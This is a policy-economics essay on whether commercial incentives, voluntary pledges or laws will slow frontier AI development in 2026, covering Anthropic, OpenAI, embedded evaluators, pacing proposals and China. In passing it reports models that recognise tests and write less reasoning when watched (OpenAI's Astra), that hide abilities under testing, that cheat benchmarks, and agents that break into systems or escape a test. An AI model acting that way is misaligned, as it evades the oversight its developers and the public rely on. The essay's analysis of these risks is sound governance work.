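Anthropic told investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce revenue, according to Tech Trenches. In a draft that Reuters saw, the company called safety work resource-intensive, with an uncertain return. Companies have a legal reason to list every risk in an S-1, however unlikely, so an alarming passage does not show that managers expect the worst. But Anthropic had no reason to exaggerate how much safety work might slow its progress or reduce its revenue.

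According to Dagens PS, Anthropic also said in the same draft that the market would reward reliable and safe AI. The two statements are compatible if safety costs money at first but pays off in the long run. Amodei has long argued that the market rewards safety. He told Fortune in 2025 that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025).

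Anthropic also explained that waiting could cost it revenue, because new models drive customers' use of its services. Two customers supplied almost a quarter of its revenue in 2025, and many of its largest customers have no long contracts. Such customers could quickly leave a developer that is unsafe, as Zuckerberg expects, but also one that is slow to release new models.

NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes a warning that other developers may not adopt similar safety measures, so Anthropic's own caution may not remove the danger. David Hsu of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race in which capability might outpace safety.

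Mowshowitz concluded from the S-1 that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators but would not otherwise slow down unless the whole industry did. He also read its central business plan as using AI to build better AI, and said the company claimed it would lose to rivals if this failed. The six-week delay and the 14-day rule count somewhat against his first conclusion, since Anthropic adopted both on its own. But both periods are short, and neither measure commits Anthropic to letting a rival take the lead.

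Anthropic's restraint may also owe little to commercial incentives. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that it is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against its stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects. The seven founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. In *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), a Los Angeles Times columnist complains that public shareholders have no say in running the company. But the same arrangement lets the founders choose caution even when it reduces profits. If they held back Mythos out of conviction, we can infer little from the case about a developer that is less worried or under more pressure from shareholders.

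### Promises that gave way

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* calls this the only binding commitment in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The July version of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has a separate appendix for commitments related to competitors.

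A developer following the new rule behaves much like the leader in *Racing to the Precipice*, taking precautions when it is far enough ahead and cutting them when it is not. Anthropic was arguably more honest to write this down than to leave in place a promise it expected to break. But the pledge no longer applies in a close race, where it mattered most.

Anthropic had weakened a smaller promise earlier. Its 2023 policy sorted models into safety levels, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. It promised to define level 4, including tests that would give early warning of level-4 abilities, before it reached level 3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 in May 2025 without having published those tests. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in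 October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. Anthropic also pointed out that it had defined the abilities that would put a model at level 4.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. Rodriguez criticises the clause as permission to cut corners if someone else does.

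One argument for such a clause is that withholding a dangerous ability may protect very few people if a rival has already made it widely available. But if every developer adopted the clause, one careless release could lead all of them to lower their standards. The clause also fits poorly with Altman's remark at Dreamforce that a developer should not make slowing down conditional on its rivals.

Astra's release in September 2026 was a harder test of OpenAI's caution. According to Rodriguez, outside testers found that the model could tell about half the time that it was being tested. When told that people were reading its written reasoning, the model wrote much less down. Good behaviour in tests was therefore weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. OpenAI released Astra even though the testers had told the company that they could not determine whether the model was safe.

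The testers had not found Astra to be unsafe, and OpenAI took some precautions. It gave the model to a limited set of organisations first, and the public version refuses advanced hacking requests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Those limits reduce misuse by customers but do less to address the testers' worry that a model might behave well only while it thought someone was watching. OpenAI would have withheld Astra if it had followed a rule of waiting for evidence of safety.

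Anthropic also kept releasing models, including Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's call to slow down. According to Dagens PS, the company said the call concerned future models that could fully automate AI research, for which existing safeguards would not be enough. That distinction is reasonable, and Amodei had said from the start that training would continue. But the distinction also let Anthropic ask for restraint without giving up a product it needed to compete with Astra.

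Google's AI chief, Demis Hassabis, also supported Amodei's call, and Google kept releasing models. It launched Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September, ten days before the call, and announced its new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September (9to5Google, *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model*, 2026). But Google restricted access to Argon at first, and Mowshowitz, reviewing Anthropic's S-1 in late October, described the model as still in its evaluation period. A developer can announce a model early to impress customers and investors while staying cautious about who may use it.

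### How large is the penalty?

Sales after the summer's incidents are a rough clue to p. Anthropic disclosed the first of its models' break-ins at the end of July, and its third-quarter revenue still rose 47% from the second quarter, to $16.96 billion. But revenue had grown 147% the quarter before, and at that rate it would have reached about $28.6 billion. A deliberately high estimate of the penalty would attribute the whole $11.7 billion difference to the break-ins.

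Anthropic's slower growth doesn't show that buyers punish developers for accidents. Few companies could grow by 147% for two quarters in a row. Mowshowitz lists several more likely causes of the slowdown, including unpopular models, customers' concerns about how long Anthropic kept their data, and the strength of Astra. In his view, Anthropic also did worse than OpenAI that quarter. OpenAI's agents had carried out the far larger attack, so if buyers were punishing developers for accidents, other differences between the products mattered more.

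Investors did not abandon OpenAI either. In September it was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March, according to Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026). The new valuation was a target, and the rise might have been larger without the attack. OpenAI is not publicly traded, so there is no daily share price to compare before and after the news.

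Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay, adding about $190 billion to the company's value. This would be strong support for Zuckerberg if investors were rewarding the delay, but *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* gives three other reasons for the rise. MSCI was adding Anthropic to its stock indexes at the close of trading, so funds that follow those indexes had to buy the shares. There were also reports of a coming announcement on encryption and rumours of strong November sales.

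Investors could read about the delay in the S-1 from October, so the share price may already have reflected much of its effect. The shares slipped the next day, and another German report, *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026), concludes that outsiders cannot tell what caused the rise. The safest inference is that investors did not see the six-week delay as a disaster.

Shares in AI companies had moved the other way in September, falling sharply after Amodei called for a slowdown and Altman and Musk agreed, Dagens PS reports. Investors may have feared that a longer industry-wide slowdown would reduce profits, or the dangers Amodei described may have frightened them. But Anthropic's existing investors said that slower releases would not hurt near-term earnings because demand for current models was so strong, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Pushes Multi-Trillion-Dollar Market Debut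 To November*.

Rough arithmetic shows why they might be right about a short delay. Anthropic took in about $1.3 billion a week in the third quarter. If its next flagship model would raise revenue by 20%, delaying it by six weeks would cost about $1.6 billion. An accident that cut 10% from the company's market value of $1.42 trillion would cost shareholders $142 billion. The delay would be worth its cost if it made such an accident just over 1 percentage point less likely.

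The result changes if customers leave during the delay and never return. If Anthropic permanently lost business worth 5% of its market value, the delay would cost a further $71 billion. To break even, it would have to make the accident about 51 percentage points less likely. The 20%, 10% and 5% are guesses, but the comparison shows that the disagreement depends on whether a developer can catch up after a pause. Commercial incentives can easily justify a pause if the developer expects to catch up, but rarely if it could lose its place at the frontier. The more AI speeds up research, the more pauses will carry that risk.

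None of these figures shows what a far worse accident would do to a developer. The break-ins of 2026 did little harm to paying customers, and the damage could be repaired. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* predicts that safety failures will hurt investors through lawsuits, regulation, security costs, slower deployment and lost trust among business customers, all of which could take years. An incident may even attract some buyers, because breaking into a well-defended company shows that an agent is capable.

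### Can a careful developer pull the others up?

Amodei's race to the top would change the incentives in the game, because a developer earns more by holding back if its care wins customers and staff from rivals. Besides competing for recruits, Amodei says, a developer can make the rest safer by publishing safety techniques that other companies can adopt and detailed accounts of risk that help society oversee developers. He says that a race to the top does not mean racing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

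Developers have copied some of Anthropic's practices. Other leading companies published their own safety policies after Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Obsolete notes, and Altman promised to match its embedded evaluators. Anthropic's reputation also drew staff, including Jacob Coxon, who joined in 2026, according to The State of AI.

Coxon resigned in September, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. He told the Wall Street Journal that the safety work at Anthropic was sincere but hard to protect when competitors were moving. His case supports Amodei's claim that talented people choose employers partly for their caution, but it also shows that an employer can recruit people through a reputation for caution and still lose them.

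Amodei concedes the theory's main difficulty, which is that a developer has more influence over its rivals when it leads, but leading also speeds up the field. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described in 2023 how Anthropic had accepted this trade-off from early on, arguing that safety research required building advanced models. Critics can reply that each strong Claude model gives OpenAI and Google a reason to hurry. Anthropic faces the same pressure, since Opus 5.5 was a response to Astra. Amodei says that Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy overall, but nobody can observe how fast or how carefully the other developers would have worked without Anthropic.

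Rivals have been most willing to copy practices that do little to reduce their lead. Developers can rewrite a safety policy, as Anthropic and OpenAI both have, and they can host an embedded evaluator without necessarily delaying a release. No rival announced a matching delay when Anthropic held back Mythos or put off pretraining. The race to the top would slow capabilities only if customers and recruits rewarded developers for the delay itself, and by enough to offset what those developers lost by falling behind.

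## What would an agreed slowdown add, and what would it cost?

If every developer had to wait, none would lose its place at the frontier by waiting. In the two-developer game, a binding rule would remove the option of releasing early, so each developer would get a payoff of 8 instead of 5. The autumn 2026 proposals differ in whom they would bind and how anyone would check compliance.

### Amodei's three steps

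The first step in Amodei's September plan is to embed evaluators in every frontier developer. He wants them to check that the developer keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains models. He calls this the key step for verifying any promise about pace, and points out that banking regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank.

Evaluators could reveal accidents that customers never hear about. In the earlier example, a developer declined a $20 million precaution because only one accident in ten became public. If evaluators raised that share to more than one in five, the developer would find the precaution worth buying.

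In the second step, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. In the third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

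The top level is surprising because Amodei otherwise rejects a pause. He may think a pause is worth having only if China joins, which would answer Mowshowitz's question.

### Five principles for a law

By November, Amodei was proposing federal legislation. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, gives a detailed summary of his five principles:

1. A developer would assess the risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before releasing it, and would disclose serious incidents.
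2. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government could block training and internal use as well as release.
3. Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, who could be officials or licensed private assessors.
4. A developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait, and there would probably be narrow exceptions for safety work.
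5. An agency would set thresholds of capability and the safeguards required at each. It would block a model that lacked them, even if the model posed no immediate danger.

Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that requiring risk reports and testing would achieve much by itself. He thinks a developer could easily game a risk report, and notes that Anthropic already has one safety document for California's law and another for its own policy. The leading developers already test their models before release. A testing law adds something only if a bad result has consequences, which depends largely on whether the agency would use its power to block a model.

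The wait in the fourth principle most directly addresses recursive self-improvement, where Zuckerberg himself expects competition to put companies that hold back at a disadvantage. In *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*, Gupta quotes Amodei comparing the wait to a "control rod", the part of a nuclear reactor that slows the chain reaction.

How much it would slow research depends on how quickly one model follows another. Suppose a new model makes research m times as fast as the previous model did, and its successor arrives T days later. If the developer has to wait w days before using the new model, the share of research it loses is

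(w / T) × (1 − 1/m)

The table assumes that each new model doubles the speed of research.

| Wait | New model every 180 days | New model every 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 4% | 8% |
| 60 days | 17% | 33% |
| 90 days | 25% | 50% |

A fixed wait therefore slows developers more as self-improvement speeds up. Anthropic's self-imposed 14-day wait would have little effect at either speed, though it may show whether such a rule is workable. A developer could also avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps, with no model "significantly" more capable than the last.

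### OpenAI's limits and the White House accord

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed limiting AI's intelligence through a series of thresholds. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people could still monitor the model.

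OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model scores lower. OpenAI calls this its closest approximation to a model's IQ and has decided to publish its own progress. But perplexity mainly reflects pretraining. Reinforcement learning can make a model a much more capable agent without making it better at predicting text, so OpenAI wants to use other tests as well.

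OpenAI also said that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Customers cannot supply that information. If developers shared standards and published their results, each would have less reason to assume that its rivals were neglecting safety.

Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had already signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Each company promises four layers of oversight:

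- controls that monitor its models during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent directors that receives the reports

A company that kept these promises would be less likely to leave its monitoring software off during a dangerous test, as OpenAI did in July. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. The accord also sets no limit on the pace of development.

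The accord starts from a principle very close to Zuckerberg's, that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Zuckerberg signed the accord and called it "a significant positive step". The accord also says that turning its steps into law may eventually make sense. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei welcomed the accord too, but argued that the public could be in danger if even one company abandoned its voluntary commitments.

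### The Sanders and Casar ban

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go much further. According to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, which reprints the sponsors' announcement, the bill would ban the development and deployment of any AI that exceeds human performance in most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also halt advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules and a review process in place. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company could lose its right to exist.

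Unlike a lawsuit, the ban would punish a developer for building the dangerous system, before any disaster, so it would deter even a company too poor to pay for the harm. Casar says the bill targets recursive self-improvement in particular, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

The definition is a problem. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* gives a broader version, taken from a summary of the bill. This version covers any AI that matches human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks" or that someone could easily modify to do so. A prosecutor could argue that some models already on sale in 2026 met that description.

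The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that the bill faced long odds in September, when Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats take control in January 2027, which improves the prospects for the bill and for Amodei's outline. But Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* points out that Trump can veto either. Trump told the United Nations in September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in".

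| Proposal | Gap in market incentives | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Customers and victims do not learn of accidents inside a developer | Evaluators can report a danger but cannot stop it |
| Risk assessments and tests before training | Customers have no influence over a model that is not on sale | Developers may game the assessments |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | Competition rewards the fastest self-improvement | Many small improvements might escape the rule |
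| Thresholds with power to block | A developer that holds back alone loses ground | An agency must measure capability and be willing to act |
| OpenAI's limits | No developer knows what standards its rivals follow | OpenAI has not said who would enforce them |
| White House accord | Managers may neglect internal controls | It is voluntary and does not limit pace |
| Sanders and Casar ban | No company could pay for the worst disasters | The definition is broad, and other countries might continue |

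### Would China catch up?

A slowdown in the United States could help Chinese developers, which is Trump's main reason for refusing one. How much it would help them depends on the size of the American lead, which people measure in different ways. Anthropic claims that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, the most important ingredient of frontier AI. Alberto Romero also thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to endanger the lead. But Hot Air reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November, scored only 0.6 points below GPT-6 Astra on one index. A single index is weak evidence, especially since models can cheat on benchmarks, but the result suggests that the lead in usable models may be smaller than the lead in computing power.

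Suppose American developers are eight months ahead and both countries advance at the same speed. If the Americans slow down by a quarter for a year, they lose three months of their lead, and if they slow down by half, they lose six. The losses are smaller if Chinese developers learn partly from American models, for example through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. If half of Chinese progress came from such copying, and that half slowed by the same proportion as American progress, the losses would fall to one and a half months and three months.

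Amodei proposes slowing down while widening the US lead over China by other means. InfoCom reports that he wants to block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, cut off China's remote access to data centres, protect developers' secrets and act against distillation. Mowshowitz supports these measures and agrees that the United States has room to take reasonable precautions.

The New Indian Express objects that this plan may make an agreement with China harder. It describes a two-country race modelled by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, called Subversion, the leading country pauses while the other sprints to overtake it. In the model, the second country stops sprinting if it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but not if its supply of chips is cut.

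If this is right, sharing evidence with China about accidents could do more to bring about an agreement than export controls. The controls might still keep China from winning while it rushes to develop frontier AI. The two governments made a modest start on sharing evidence in September, when they set up a hotline for AI incidents.

China's response to Amodei has been hostile. Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman quoted by Hot Air, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. But China's safety framework warns that AI shows a self-accelerating trend towards recursive self-improvement. Chinese researchers are also pursuing it. In September, 33 of them, from ByteDance and several leading institutions, published a five-stage plan for AI that eventually improves its own successors. China's government therefore has some reason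 to share Amodei's fear, even though it rejects his plan.

### Would coordination break antitrust law?

The Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict trade. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to delay their next models, customers would have less to choose from, whatever the reason for the delay. The law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a court could treat such an agreement as a restriction on output or innovation. Existing exemptions give only partial protection. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, for example, companies that register a joint research project can still lose an antitrust lawsuit, but they avoid triple damages.

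Amodei therefore asked for an antitrust waiver so that developers could discuss joint limits on pace (Miller, 2026, *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers, regulators and some smaller companies fear the waiver would strengthen the largest developers. Altman had said in July that the main difficulty was finding a way to slow down that neither looked like collusion nor let the biggest developers use regulation to shut out competitors, according to the Russian report *«Нам не нужны новые законы»*.

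A law would largely avoid this problem. If an agency told every frontier developer to wait 60 days, the developers could comply without agreeing on anything with one another. The antitrust objection is therefore strong against the second step of the September plan but weak against the November outline or the Sanders and Casar bill.

Developers can also do much alone. Altman said in September that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. OpenAI now writes a safety case, a reasoned argument that an activity is safe enough, before any major reinforcement learning run that it expects to meaningfully improve a model's capabilities. But a developer that acts alone is still at a competitive disadvantage.

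### Would a slowdown protect the leading developers?

A company may support regulation because the rules would burden its competitors more than itself. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) calls Amodei's plan a classic case, since Anthropic has adopted embedded evaluators and wants governments to impose them on its rivals. The columnist cites the economist Bruce Yandle's phrase "Bootleggers and Baptists", which refers to Baptists who supported a ban on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons and bootleggers who supported it because it brought them customers. He says Amodei plays both roles.

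The cost of evaluators could make such a rule favour large companies. Anthropic and the consulting company Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. If Anthropic spends $200 million a year, that would be about 0.3% of its annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. The same sum would be 20% of revenue for a newcomer that takes in $1 billion a year.

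A joint slowdown could also increase the leaders' profits. Suppose each spends $10 billion on every new model and releases one a year. If they agree to release one every 18 months instead, each saves about $3.3 billion a year, and customers cannot switch to a faster leading developer because all of them have slowed. A cartel makes money in the same way. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that onerous rules would also drive small companies out of business before they could compete.

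Lawmakers can limit the burden on newcomers by regulating only the largest models. Amodei says this has always been his intention, but a critic quoted by Hot Air says sample legislation circulated by Anthropic's lobbyists would cover models trained with as few as 10²⁵ calculations. California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶, and the critic puts today's frontier models at about 10²⁷. If the critic is right, Anthropic's draft would cover models trained with a hundredth of the computing power used at the frontier. Congress could correct this simply by raising the threshold, and whether Anthropic supported the change would be a good test of its motives.

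Capability thresholds would also stop the leading developer first. If an agency blocked Anthropic's next model for lack of safeguards, Meta and xAI could keep improving their weaker models until they reached the same threshold. That would reduce Anthropic's lead, so the charge of self-interest applies better to compliance costs and agreed delays than to thresholds.

### Are the evaluators independent, and what can they see?

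Six METR employees now work inside Anthropic. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, an October Reuters report carried by CNA, says they have office space, company hardware and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can remove information in narrowly defined categories. METR may object publicly to a removal without revealing the removed information.

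Other evaluators have fewer rights. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access, with METR in the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological risks, is in the lowest and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of losing trade secrets, though Anthropic became more flexible during the talks.

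The companies' worry about secrets is reasonable. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that an evaluator may also work for Anthropic's rivals, so the company withholds its models' architecture unless there is a strong need to share it. But the information that would help a rival may be what an evaluator needs to judge a risk. Mowshowitz concludes that developers are doing something useful but have not given the full employee-like access they promised.

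Some also doubt the evaluators' independence. METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. The American Conservative objects that some of METR's money comes from Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to found Open Philanthropy, has since joined Anthropic, and his wife is Dario Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, though it says the money should eventually come from governments or a common fund, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

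More than 100 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter with minimum conditions for evaluators' independence. They said an evaluator should not be owned or governed by a frontier developer, do other significant business with one, or receive payment that depends on its findings. A law could impose these conditions and let a regulator choose the evaluators, whom developers now choose themselves. This would answer the objection better than any voluntary arrangement.

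The number of evaluators is a more practical limit. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure. Six people would need about 13 years just to read the 9.2 million records that Claude reviewed in Anthropic's search for further incidents.

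However, evaluators can check a sample of records instead of reading everything. Even a small sample gives staff a reason to follow the rules if they cannot predict which records it will include. Sampling works less well for rare events, such as a single agent escaping from a test. To detect those events, six people would have to trust software that Anthropic or another developer had built.

### Can anyone verify the pace?

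Amodei's model for a speed limit agreed with China is SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count missiles but can't detect AI self-improvement, because a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. The newspaper also cites the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which did not ban underground nuclear tests because nobody could reliably detect them from a distance.

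An evaluator inside a company can see much more. METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, relying on interviews with the company's researchers and test scores for unreleased models, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR had begun this work before it placed evaluators in the company, so its report shows that outsiders can estimate a developer's pace if the developer cooperates.

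It also shows how hard the estimate is for outsiders to check. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that the company "redacted a lot". He argued that explaining exactly what caused the acceleration would give other developers a guide to going faster. A regulator with the power to see the full report could solve this problem within one country.

A waiting period is easier to check than a rate of progress. An evaluator needs to know when training ended and which models the research teams used afterwards, and should be able to find both in the company's own records. Capability thresholds are harder to check, because a model that recognises a test can hide its abilities.

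International verification remains the weakest part of the plan. Hot Air says no Chinese company would admit Western auditors, and American developers would probably refuse Chinese ones. In June, according to Scientific American, Anthropic said a global pause would need a credible way to show that each developer had slowed. Governments might begin by limiting things they can observe, such as chips and the largest data centres. But Amodei concedes that developers might get round limits on inputs, for example by training more efficiently, and he prefers thresholds based on capability.

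### What would users and patients lose?

Most companies would lose little from a short delay because they have barely begun to use the models they can already buy. McKinsey's survey found that few were scaling agents in any one part of their business. The survey did not cover the newest models, but a company that runs no agents gains little when agents improve. Amodei's remark at Dreamforce about unused value supports this, though he has an interest in saying so.

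Suppose a company has yearly costs of $100 million, and existing models could save it $10 million a year if it used them fully. It now saves $1 million a year, and each year it reorganises enough work to raise that by another $1 million. A new model that raised the possible saving to $12 million would make no difference for nine years, so a six-month delay in its release would cost this company nothing. If the model were also easier to use and let the company reorganise 50% faster, the delay would leave its yearly savings $250,000 lower, or 0.25% of its costs.

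A software company that adopts each model on release day would lose more. If it spends $100 million a year on programmers and the new model would make them 10% more productive, a six-month delay would cost it about $5 million.

The most serious losses would be in medical research. Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose a treatment would save 100,000 lives a year, and researchers cannot develop it without the newest model. If the model comes six months late, the treatment does too, and about 50,000 more people die. If researchers could meanwhile work two-thirds as fast with an older model, the treatment would be two months late and about 17,000 more people would die.

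The total could be far higher if AI transforms medicine as a whole. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent half of these deaths, a six-month delay would lead to 15 million more deaths. The delay would still save more lives than it lost, in expectation, if it cut the chance of a catastrophe that killed all 8 billion people by more than about 0.2 percentage points. Anyone who puts the risk at zero, as Huang does, should refuse the delay. Amodei should accept it, but his critics cannot check his reasoning because he has not estimated the delay's benefit.

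The proposals would delay medical research by different amounts. Under the 60-to-90-day rule, a hospital could use a new model while its developer waited to use it for self-improvement, so the only harm to patients would be that its successors arrived later. A threshold could prevent researchers from using the model itself. An agency could reduce that harm by allowing supervised access for medicine, much as Anthropic gave Mythos to selected partners before its general release. The Sanders and Casar bill would delay medical research the most because it would stop advanced development for an unknown period.

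### What would developers do with the time?

Extra time is useful only if safety work needs it. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the wait would let people stay involved in AI development, test models more thoroughly and improve their protections. METR expects a full investigation of an incident to take weeks or months, so a wait of 60 to 90 days, unlike one of 14 days, would often be long enough to finish the investigation before the model involved helped to build another model.

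Other work has no clear end. Altman says progress will soon depend on monitoring and alignment, but nobody knows how long it will take to make a model's reasoning reliable enough to monitor. A fixed delay could end with the problem unsolved. Amodei's thresholds would handle this better, because a developer could proceed only once it had the safeguards, however long they took. If the safeguards proved impossible to build, the thresholds would amount to a ban.

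Amodei also wants time for the public to decide how to use AI. Developers cannot decide this for them, and a few months would be too short for an election or most legislation. Common Dreams reports that some safety experts consider his whole proposal too weak to stop the most dangerous advances.

### Might the market slow the frontier anyway?

Huang believes companies will hold back unsafe products without an agreement. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* reports his advice not to release a doubtful product. But a developer could follow that advice and still keep improving the model internally.

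Slow adoption might also reduce the pressure to build new models. If most customers are not yet making full use of existing models, a developer may earn more by helping them do so than by spending billions on a new one. But the customers who spend most on AI tend to want the newest model, and a developer that can use AI to do its research gains from a better model even if nobody buys it. METR found that development at Anthropic was accelerating in the same months that its chief executive was calling for a slowdown.

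A law based on thresholds would matter only if the market failed to slow frontier development. If the market did slow it, the law would place little burden on developers, because safeguards would usually be ready before a more capable model required them.
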